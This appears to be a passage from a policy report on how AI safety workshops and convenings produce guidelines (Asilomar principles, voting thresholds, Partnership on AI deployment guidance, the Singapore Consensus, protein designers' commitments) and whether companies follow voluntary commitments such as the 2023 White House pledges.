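Others oppose an exemption because they think useful cooperation is already legal. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said any leading AI company with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one by 17 September. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, making it much broader than a waiver for conversations.

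Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted the agencies to explain what is allowed. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber doesn't name the experts, so readers can't check whether any of them work for AI companies. The Chatham House Rule creates the same problem.

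Such guidance could be modelled on a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, provided they avoided matters such as prices, output and business plans. Woodward said in September that the government was considering an update to cover AI, but it doesn't appear to have published one by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. In the meantime, companies can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter", in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the project. One of the Chamber's experts hoped the department would reply promptly.

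In guidance, an agency tells companies how it plans to use its own discretion. Judges may find the guidance persuasive, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, as the California class action illustrates. An agency also can't create an exemption by reinterpreting the law, so only an act of Congress would reliably protect companies from such suits.

For workshops on crisis lines or methods of testing chatbots, OpenAI therefore seems right that companies can do a great deal without a waiver if they keep their business decisions separate. The regular company meetings planned under the White House Accord of September 2026, and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could stay within the same limits. An agreed slowdown is much harder to defend under current law. An exemption for a slowdown would also do the most to protect large companies from competition,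 which gives the people best placed to grant it the strongest reason to hesitate.

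## How discussion becomes a written guideline

Once the lawyers are satisfied, the convener does most of the writing, condensing two days of discussion into a few pages. Most of the ideas come from the participants, and some can be lost at any stage.

### From interviews to a finished text

The writing starts before the meeting, when organisers gather views to decide what will be discussed. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 workshop on how people and AI systems can work together. All 70 participants first completed a survey about future directions for the field and barriers to progress, which the organisers used to identify discussion topics. A survey gives participants some influence over the agenda, but the organisers write the questions, and a participant who thinks the whole field is heading the wrong way can't easily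 say so in an answer about barriers to progress. Interviews, like those everyone.AI held before the iRAISE Lab, leave more room for views the organisers didn't expect, though the organisers still choose whom to interview and what to take from the answers.

Participants then receive a background paper, such as the one Partnership on AI gave out before its suicide-prevention workshop. Whoever writes it has a lot of influence, because people tend to discuss what the paper covers and overlook what it omits. A concrete exercise can correct for this. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, writing sample replies at the iRAISE Lab showed that everyone.AI's draft classification didn't properly separate a supportive tone from agreement, flattery and real help with thinking.

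Small groups let more people speak, but they lose information too. Chen and colleagues review research showing that teams concentrate on what all their members already know and neglect what only one member knows. Ideas also get lost because only one person can talk at a time or because people fear being judged, and a group may agree before it has explored the alternatives. If a crisis-line worker is the only participant who knows that many callers hang up when she transfers them, the group may have moved to another topic before she gets a turn to say so.

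Any point the note-taker leaves out is probably lost. At the September 2025 workshop, both facilitators and participants wrote summaries, which gives some protection against omissions. But if the notes don't record who spoke, the drafter may not know whether several people made a point or one person repeated it.

Even careful drafting can change a statement's meaning. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected public statements about how an AI should behave and turned them into principles for training a model. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. The researchers then reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several responses might be respectful enough to meet the original standard, but the new wording favors the most respectful one.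 The researchers acknowledge that such decisions affect how well the principles represent the public's views.

A round of comments lets participants catch these changes, but it favours organisations with staff to spare, such as a company whose lawyer can check every line, over a parent who may have one free evening. Comments also work better if they can reopen the discussion. Carl Miller, a participation expert quoted in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), thinks the process should move back and forth between the general and the particular. Representatives of vTaiwan, a public consultation project, similarly said they treat agreed statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

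Finally, the convener decides whose names appear. Neugnot-Cerioli lists 17 experts she consulted, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and states that this doesn't imply they endorse her conclusions. Some readers will take the names as support anyway. The research team also revised the classification after the iRAISE Lab, so the participants' agreement doesn't automatically extend to the final version. Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach, with seven authors from two universities signing a paper that draws on discussions among people from 43 institutions.

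### The 2017 Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had voted on their own statement in 1975. The five-day meeting had 150 participants, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, according to the research institute IIIM (2017), whose director attended.

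The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers produced a list of principles:

1. They reviewed reports on AI's opportunities and threats, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles.
3. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, then revised the set significantly.
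4. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, wrote several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on how strongly they supported each version of each principle.

The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23. Attendees therefore had real influence over the text, but the organisers chose the reports, judged what overlapped and set the threshold. Gizmodo reported that discussions were often contentious. FLI's account omits the vote counts and the principles that failed, so outsiders can't tell from it what the attendees disagreed about.

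The 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) vary a lot in how much they require. Principle 14 reads: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." A company could cite almost any popular product as an example. Showing that a company had violated the principle would be hard, because nobody knows how many people it could have benefited.

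Principle 8 covers AI in judicial decisions and requires "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Software that scores defendants for a court fails this requirement if nobody can explain the scores. People could still disagree about what counts as satisfactory, but they would have a particular explanation to evaluate.

Nearly 2,300 people had endorsed the list when Gizmodo reported on it in 2017, and FLI's page now shows 5,720 signatures. FLI calls it one of the most influential sets of AI governance principles, though FLI is hardly a neutral judge. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites the principles, but it is a resolution and doesn't regulate companies as a statute would. Gizmodo noted in 2017 that the principles came with no provision for enforcing or updating them.

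### The arithmetic of a threshold

If n people vote and a text needs k votes in favour, any n − k + 1 people can block it by withholding their support. The table applies this to a workshop with 100 voters, 25 of whom work for AI companies.

| Rule | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block | Can the 25 company staff block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | No |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | No |
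| 75% | 75 | 26 | No, but they need only one ally |
| 90% | 90 | 11 | Yes |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | Yes |

Under a 90% rule, 11 of the 25 company staff can block any text, even if the other 14 support it. At Asilomar, if all 150 participants voted, a principle needed 135 votes, so any 16 people could block it.

Any 11 academics could also veto a text that the companies liked. But a veto is most useful to people who are content with the status quo. If a guideline on chatbots fails, the companies carry on selling their products, and the people who wanted the products to change get nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists what a good process for choosing AI principles needs to be: fair, in the sense of giving no party an arbitrary advantage, as well as concrete, stable, comprehensive and inclusive. A 90% rule looks inclusive, but it isn't obviously fair if one side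 does well whenever the vote fails.

The convener must also decide how to count people who don't vote. If 150 people attend and 100 answer the final survey, 90 votes in favour are 90% of the answers but 60% of the attendees.

### Why high thresholds favour general wording

Suppose a draft recommends that a chatbot show a crisis line in its first reply to a suicidal user, ask a follow-up question and offer to help contact a friend. Of the 100 voters, four dislike only the first measure, four others only the second, and another four only the third. Each measure would get 96% on its own. If all 12 vote against the whole draft because of the one measure they dislike, it gets 88% and fails. The convener could hold three separate votes, but late on the last afternoon it is tempting to replace all three measures with "chatbots should respond responsibly to users in crisis", which hardly anyone would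 oppose.

General wording also lets people support the same sentence for different reasons. The first Asilomar principle calls for "beneficial intelligence". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He thought the important thing was to make developers consider the consequences of their tools. That is a fair defence of an early text, but a company can consider the consequences and still release the product unchanged.

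Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, was more worried about undefined terms. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he asked of the safety principle, "Who can object to the safety one?" and pointed out that "beneficial" means different things to different people. Another principle calls for efforts "commensurate" with the expected impact of a risk. Lin wondered whether that meant considering the harm's likelihood, its severity or some combination, since the answers could lead to different policies.

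Political scientists have a similar idea about treaties. Under what Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious program, if every party must agree, the least enthusiastic one determines how far the agreement can go. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, object that the law applies only under particular conditions and that some international bodies decide by majority vote. A 90% rule falls between unanimity and majority voting, since one reluctant company can't block a text but a small group can.

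The wording of the Asilomar principles partly supports the claim. None of the 23 principles sets a deadline or a numerical limit, and many include a qualifier that is open to interpretation, such as "where applicable and feasible" in the principle on safety. Two of the principles on future risks use the word "must", but they concern catastrophic risks and AI that improves itself, so they restricted few if any of the products on sale in 2017.

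Principle 8 is an exception, since it passed the same threshold with fairly specific wording. Perhaps few participants sold software to courts, so few had reason to object to the detail. The threshold may not be the main reason the other principles are vague. The organisers had looked for overlap from the start, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the small groups as looking for principles "we could all agree on", so the list might have been almost as general with a threshold of 60%.

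The iRAISE Lab's limits for under-18s also suggest that agreement is easier when a rule would affect less of the companies' business. Neugnot-Cerioli reports strong agreement on these limits but no numerical threshold. The ban on romantic roleplay is specific, but few companies would want to publicly defend such roleplay with teenagers. The unresolved questions, such as whether to cover general-purpose products, would affect far more of the companies' business.

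### Majority votes, organisers' reports and recorded dissent

Under a simple majority rule, the 75 participants from outside the companies could pass a strict limit on teenagers' chats, worded as specifically as they liked, even if all 25 company staff voted against it. Those staff are also the people who would have to put the limit into practice.

A report by the organisers needs no vote, so nobody can veto it. It can include an unpopular idea or a precise recommendation, and it is quick to produce. Chen and colleagues used this approach, drawing recurring themes from the discussions and written summaries. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether 60 of the 70 participants supported a theme or six did, or which views are the participants' and which are the authors'.

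A text can also record disagreement, and a convener has several ways to do it:

- **Separate lists.** Neugnot-Cerioli lists contested questions apart from the agreed limits, so readers can see what remains open, though not who took which side.
- **Competing versions.** The Asilomar organisers had a level of support for each version of each principle. A convener with such figures could print the rival versions side by side.
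- **Signed reservations.** The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the Asilomar principles but told FLI that one of them bothered him. It warns against assuming limits on what AI could do, and he thought it distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. FLI published his comment separately from the list, where fewer readers would see it.
- **Support for each clause.** *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) gives figures for three policies drafted with public input, including one on vaccine information. Overall support for each policy was between 75% and 81%, while support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. A 90% rule would have thrown out all three policies, along with the information about which clauses people liked.

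That project also measured "bridging support", the level of support in the least supportive of a set of demographic groups. A workshop could do the same with sectors. If all 75 outsiders support a limit on teenagers' chats and all 25 company staff oppose it, overall support is 75% and support in the lowest sector is zero. Readers can see the dispute from the second figure without anyone being named, although they might guess how each company voted if only two or three were present.

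Recording dissent also gives participants less reason to compromise, because they can register an objection instead. A company can later cite the objection when it ignores the text.

### Whether broad agreement makes a text more useful

Defenders of high voting thresholds can reply that a voluntary guideline works only if companies choose to follow it, and that a company will find it more awkward to reject a text it voted for than one it voted against. This is a good argument against passing guidelines over the objections of every company, but it doesn't show that a vague text will change what companies do.

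Medicine has better evidence on that question, because researchers can check whether doctors follow their guidelines. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Clear recommendations may cover easier cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that wording made the difference. But *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes an experiment by Shekelle and colleagues in which doctors decided which tests to order for invented patients. Those with specific guidelines ordered more appropriate tests and fewer inappropriate ones than those with non-specific guidelines.

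If the Dutch rates applied to chatbot companies and 90% of them accepted a vague guideline, companies overall would follow it about 32% of the time (0.9 × 0.35). If only half accepted a clear one, companies overall would follow it about 34% of the time (0.5 × 0.67). Companies differ from doctors, and a company may prefer vague wording because it doesn't want to change. Still, the example shows that a convener could accept much less agreement in exchange for a clearer guideline without reducing how often companies follow it.

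A convener can sometimes get both broad agreement and specific guidance by putting a general principle to a vote that requires 90% approval, then listing specific ways to meet it underneath, each with its own level of support. These specifics should probably include reasons. In *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, therapists were more willing to follow recommendations that specified what to do, for whom and why than ones that specified only what to do.

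## What AI workshops have produced and what was adopted

The type of text a meeting produces, like its wording, limits how much effect the text can have. Meetings on AI have produced at least six types, listed here from least to most demanding for a company.

- A summary of discussion tells outsiders what the participants said. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, summarise a 2020 meeting on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.
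- A research agenda lists problems that somebody should study. A conference in Singapore led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).
- General principles set goals and leave the means open, as most of the 2017 Asilomar principles do.
- Practice guidance describes steps a company should take, as in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023).
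- A test or reporting form gives people something to run or fill in. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems.
- A signed commitment puts names to a promise. More than 170 scientists who lead protein-design teams signed one in 2024.

This order is based on what the wording requires, not on how much companies change. A company can sign a promise and not act on it, while a routine reporting form can become part of an employee's job. Who signs also matters, because a scientist's promise doesn't bind her employer.

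### How to tell whether a workshop changed practice

When organisers say a workshop had an impact, they may mean that a text came out, that a company endorsed it, or that a company changed a product or policy because of it. Publication is easy to confirm. Confirming endorsement requires a statement from the company, since staff who attend or sign may be speaking only for themselves. Influence on a product or policy is the hardest to show, because it depends on what the company would have done anyway.

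Suppose a chatbot company attends a workshop in March and adds a crisis line in May. Before crediting the workshop, an outsider would want to know:

1. whether the company already had the feature, or was building it, before March;
2. whether the workshop's text recommends that feature in particular;
3. whether a company document, such as a safety policy or release notes, gives the text as a reason;
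4. whether rivals that stayed away added the feature at about the same time, which would suggest a common cause such as a lawsuit.

Company documents are often the best evidence available, but they can overstate or understate a workshop's influence. A company may cite a workshop to look cooperative when it had already planned the change. It may also leave out a workshop that did persuade it, because its lawyers don't want to imply that the old product was unsafe. A missing citation therefore doesn't show that a workshop had no influence.

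### From GPT-3 to the first shared deployment practices

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford HAI and other universities met under the Chatham House Rule to discuss GPT-3, one of the largest language models at the time. They included computer scientists, linguists, philosophers and political scientists. According to Tamkin and colleagues, participants widely agreed that developers at the frontier should use their position to set norms for the field. Some thought these developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results.

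The summary doesn't specify what the norms should be. It ends with ten research questions, such as how to decide who gets access to powerful models and how cheaply someone could use them to spread disinformation. Participants suggested nine ways to reduce bias, and some thought developers should avoid certain uses. The summary gives managing a suicide hotline as an example of a task much harder to do safely than simple text matching. Less than six years later, OpenAI hosted a workshop on what its chatbot should say to suicidal users.

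A company can't really endorse a summary like this because it contains nothing to follow. Any effect on products would also be hard to trace, since work that matches the participants' ideas may already have been under way. For example, participants predicted that models combining text with other kinds of data would become more common. OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 trained on images as well as text, shortly afterwards, but it had almost certainly been building DALL-E before the meeting. Participants also suggested training models on human feedback, which later became a standard way to make chatbots, but OpenAI had been researching that method since 2017.

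The summary reached at least one other company's research when Anthropic's paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) cited it. But Deep Ganguli and Jack Clark worked on both texts, so the citation mostly shows that they took their ideas to a new employer.

In June 2022, three developers published the kind of norms that participants had called for. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommend that companies offering language models:

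- publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce them, for instance by filtering content or approving applications before they launch;
- evaluate their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document the weaknesses that remain;
- seek advice from a wide range of people, share what they learn about misuse, and hold vendors to high standards in how they treat the workers who review outputs.

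The three companies mention no workshop, and no university co-wrote their text, so it is closer to an industry statement than to the product of a convening. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models* (2022) presents it alongside a 2021 article in which Tamkin and Ganguli urged those at the cutting edge to set norms for others. The sequence is plausible, but this doesn't show that the article or the 2020 meeting prompted the companies to act.

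OpenAI was already doing much of what the joint statement recommends before it was written. By the time of the 2020 meeting, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface that let it control how customers used the model. Three months before the joint statement, it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which drew on the misuse it had seen. The three companies also say they based the recommendations on their experience of offering models through such interfaces. Cohere or AI21 Labs may have changed something to agree on the text, but the statement doesn't mention any such change.

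Other companies praised the recommendations without promising to follow them. Anthropic called them "an important step", Google called them "a thoughtful step", and Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts". Only three companies had made the recommendations, though a reader skimming the page might count six. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, commended the three for outlining "high-level principles". He wanted academics and civil society to help develop more detailed ones, partly because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

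The three companies expected their recommendations to change significantly and promised to update them. OpenAI's page still has the preliminary version. Later texts have overtaken it, including the White House commitments of July 2023, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

### The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance

The Partnership on AI's next project fit Percy Liang's request for more voices and more detail fairly well. In *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, the Partnership announced a dialogue among different sectors to agree on how companies should release large models. On 24 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit, it published draft guidance for public comment. According to Partnership on AI (2023), the contributors came from civil society, academia, Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere.

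The guidance is much more specific than the 2022 recommendations. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that a developer uses a website to get a list of practices suited to its model's capabilities. For a frontier model with a restricted release, Partnership on AI (2024) recommends studying what could go wrong when other companies build the model into unexpected products. It also recommends red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem. The guidance recommends testing a model internally and releasing it to a limited group first, though it describes this practice as emerging and less explored.

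The Partnership took comments until 15 January 2024 and had planned to publish an update later that year. In November 2024 it extended the guidance to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. Many companion apps come from this last group, which the Partnership later left out of its suicide-prevention workshop.

Staff from Meta and Microsoft helped with the guidance, but neither company appears to have said publicly that it follows the guidance. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists it in its catalogue, which may help developers find it but doesn't show whether they use it.

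A company that follows every item on the Partnership's list might not be doing so because of the Partnership. Participants in the 2020 GPT-3 meeting had already discussed using trusted partners and limited commercial releases to find a model's faults. A developer that does both in 2026 could be following the Partnership's guidance, its own safety policy, the White House commitments or the EU's code of practice. Separating these influences would require finding an unusual recommendation that is in the Partnership's guidance but in none of these other sources, and that later appears in a company's policy. The Partnership would be well placed to look for one, since it can ask its members.

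The guidance is still on the Partnership's website, and the Partnership has published nothing newer that clearly replaces it, but this doesn't show that developers use it.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

The Partnership's guidance mainly concerns outsiders whom a developer has invited to test its model. A 2024 workshop on outside evaluation also considered uninvited testers. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot may not know where to report it, and may have broken the company's terms of service by looking for it. Longpre and colleagues, who include specialists in software security, machine learning and law, developed proposals on the subject in their 2025 paper.

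They propose three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form to describe each flaw and how to reproduce it. Companies would run disclosure programmes and promise not to punish people who report flaws in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same problem, since a trick that works on one chatbot often works on several.

It is easier to check whether companies have adopted a form than whether they have adopted a set of principles. Outsiders can check whether a company accepts the form, and a company that does could publish how many reports it receives and how long it takes to fix each flaw. It isn't clear that any large developer has adopted this form. If a company opened a disclosure programme, that alone wouldn't show that the workshop had influenced it, because software companies had been paying outsiders to report security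 bugs for many years, and some AI developers had begun to do the same.

It would be easy to give the workshop too much credit for the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. Both companies agreed to more outside scrutiny, as the 2025 paper had urged, but these evaluators work with the company's permission, and the paper is largely about protecting people who don't have it. The July attack on Hugging Face is also a likelier cause than a workshop held two years earlier.

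### The Singapore Consensus

Longpre also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a much broader attempt to decide what AI safety researchers should work on. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had written a consultation draft, which they revised several times after participants commented in writing and in person. The resulting agenda covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release.

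The committee left out research on policy and emphasized work that rivals lose little by sharing. It compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information. These choices probably made the agenda easier to agree on, especially since both American and Chinese researchers took part.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which says that contributors' views don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations. An employee's participation therefore didn't amount to the company endorsing the agenda.

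Cause and effect are especially hard to separate here because the committee drew on earlier research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Anthropic now funds a project that matches the consensus, it may just be following its own earlier agenda. Better evidence of influence would be a company starting work on a topic missing from its own agenda, or a funder changing its grants and citing the consensus as the reason.

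In May 2026, participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to update the agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appears in the 2025 list.

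A companion report covers AI agents, which can act on their own with little human oversight. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. These principles bring the Singapore process closer to guidance for practice. But the report draws on what leading developers say they already do, so a developer may not need to change anything to follow it. It could still matter to a smaller company that has just started using agents and has no safety team to write its own rules.

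The 2026 agenda also shows that the 2024 workshop's problem largely remains. It describes AI auditing as developing but immature, and lists secure access for outside evaluators and shared incident reporting among the needs common to every area. Its contributors acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For child sexual abuse material, they think the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting developers to standardise and adopt safeguards, which a research agenda can do little to change.

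### The protein designers' commitments

The protein designers' case has the best evidence of the six, including a company's mention of its scientists' signatures and a survey of developers' practices across the field. Protein-design models help scientists create new medicines and vaccines, but someone could also use them to design toxins or make a virus more dangerous. On 25 October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on these risks in Seattle. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* says the guests included computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and the White House science office. The institute planned from the start to help develop voluntary guidelines, according to its *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023). Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the resulting statement, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975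 Asilomar conference was their explicit model.

The organisers released the statement in early 2024. Signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in models, to run these tests before releasing a model, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders (*AI and biosecurity*, 2024). They also agreed to report worrying research practices. The promises are fairly specific, and outsiders could check some of them, but the organisers said they did not intend to enforce any.

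Almost all of the endorsements are personal. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed, but UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) says that a signature doesn't imply an institution's endorsement. No Google DeepMind researcher was among the early signatories, even though the company had built AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting protein structures. A spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles and said the company had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. A developer may therefore take precautions without signing the statement.

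The closest thing to a company endorsement comes from EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers. When it launched its protein model ESM3 in June 2024, the company announced that the model's scientific team were among the statement's more than 160 signatories (EvolutionaryScale, 2024). It also adopted a framework for responsible development. One of the framework's main promises, to evaluate models' risks rigorously before public deployment, closely matches the commitments.

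EvolutionaryScale also built a safeguard into the open version of ESM3. Before training the model, it removed data on viruses, and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

The commitments may have influenced the framework. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference and "new principles and recommendations" from researchers in biological design, which probably include the 2024 statement, though the company doesn't name it there. The link to the removal of virus data is weaker. Published accounts of the statement mention tests, reporting and DNA purchases, but not removing training data. Developers also choose data before training a model, so EvolutionaryScale could have made this decision before the statement came out.

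*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a rough check on the rest of the field. Its database covers 1,196 biology models released since about September 2024, after the commitments came out. Only 2.3% of them, about 28 models, reported tests for dangerous capabilities. Of those, 68% were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, which leaves about nine specialised biology models. Among models other than frontier language models, only 1.4% had any safeguards.

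Epoch AI didn't count signatories separately, so these figures can't show how many kept their promises. Many of the models came from people who never signed, and some signatories may have released nothing. Language models extracted most of the data from published papers, so the data would leave out any test that scientists ran but didn't write up. But nearly 200 scientists have signed, and if one in ten had released one model since September 2024 and published a test of its dangerous capabilities, there would be about 20 such models, more than twice as many as Epoch AI found. Widespread compliance with the promise to test before release therefore seems unlikely, unless most signatories have released no new models or have kept their results private.

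Testing for dangerous biological capabilities is now standard among developers of frontier language models, most of which are large companies with safety teams. Universities produce most biology models, however, and a small laboratory may have neither the money nor the expertise to test for misuse. Some signatories may have sincerely made a promise they lacked the resources to keep.

The commitments have led to more detailed proposals, though not to a binding rule. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* describes another meeting, held in January 2025, that built on them and recommended actions for scientists, policy staff and funders. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of biology models still have no legal requirements or standard framework for reducing misuse, and that those who add safeguards generally do so ad hoc, without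 outside testing. It recommends reviewing risks and benefits before anyone trains a potentially dangerous model, and says funders are well placed to insist on this. The review would be voluntary at first and, if it proved useful and practical, would become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

Support for compulsory rules has also grown alongside the promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by the biotechnology magazine GEN, calls for Congress to require screening by law.

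## Whether companies keep to voluntary guidelines

The organisers of the protein designers' statement decided against enforcing it, and few AI workshops have planned for enforcement. People can still keep a promise without enforcement if doing so takes little money or effort, or if they care enough about it. When a safeguard is expensive, a company usually needs some other reason to keep it.

### Ways to hold a company to a text

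Suppose a chatbot company would save 20 by dropping a safeguard it had promised, and would lose 50 in customers and reputation if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is 5, so a company that cares only about money drops the safeguard. If an auditor raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to 25, so the company keeps the safeguard. Enforcement works by raising the chance of discovery, the resulting loss, or both.

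Public reporting is the cheapest way to find out whether companies keep their promises. The company publishes what it has done about each promise, and journalists, customers and rivals can compare the report with the company's products. Because the company writes the report itself, reporting works best for promises that outsiders can check, such as showing a crisis line in the first reply.

An outside audit relies less on the company's own account. The auditor inspects records, interviews staff or tests the product, then reports to an association, a regulator or the public. The Global Network Initiative, for example, arranges outside assessments of internet companies' conduct on privacy and free expression. An audit can still miss a lot if the company chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

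An association can also expel a member that ignores its rules, but this penalizes the member only if membership is valuable. An association that depends on its largest members' fees will hesitate to expel one of them. Competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

Customers can make a voluntary guideline binding by writing it into a contract. If a hospital does this when it buys a chatbot, a supplier that ignores the guideline is in breach. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) presents soft law as a way to promote responsible purchasing of AI. Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, if a company ignores a guideline. Marchant gives an example from science, where the top journals publish stem cell research only if the researchers show that they followed agreed standards. But teenagers who use a free companion app don't negotiate contracts,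 so the company that makes it may never face this kind of pressure.

A public promise can have legal consequences even if the guideline behind it has none. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertises that its chatbot always gives suicidal users a crisis number, and the chatbot often doesn't, the FTC could take action. It would have a much weaker case against a company that had said only that it takes safety seriously. A company can also openly withdraw a promise so that it no longer misleads anyone.

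California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own published safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The largest developers could easily afford such a fine, but an official finding against them would be embarrassing.

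### Why an unsigned report is hard to enforce

Suppose a workshop recommends testing whether chatbots keep offering help throughout long conversations, but no company signs the report or promises to publish its results. Outsiders can still test the chatbots, but a company whose chatbot fails has broken no promise. The group dissolved when the meeting ended, so it can't expel anyone. The FTC has no claim to examine, because a company doesn't make a claim to consumers about its product by sending an employee to a workshop.

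Customers and insurers can adopt a guideline without the AI company's consent. For example, a health system could require its suppliers to follow the Coalition for Health AI's guide to wellness apps, even though no large AI developer helped write it. A convener that can't get companies to sign might therefore do better to approach large buyers instead.

Weak enforcement is common in AI soft law. Only about 30% of the 634 programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's count mentioned any enforcement mechanism, and even that figure probably overstates how much enforcement there is. As Brookings explains, the mechanisms include internal ones, such as committees and procedures within an organisation. A programme could therefore be among the 30% without letting an outsider check anything.

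### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies' commitments to the White House are a more favourable case, because the companies signed by name and made their promises to a government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

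The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

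The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average scores for individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
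| Testing models for dangerous or harmful behaviour | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

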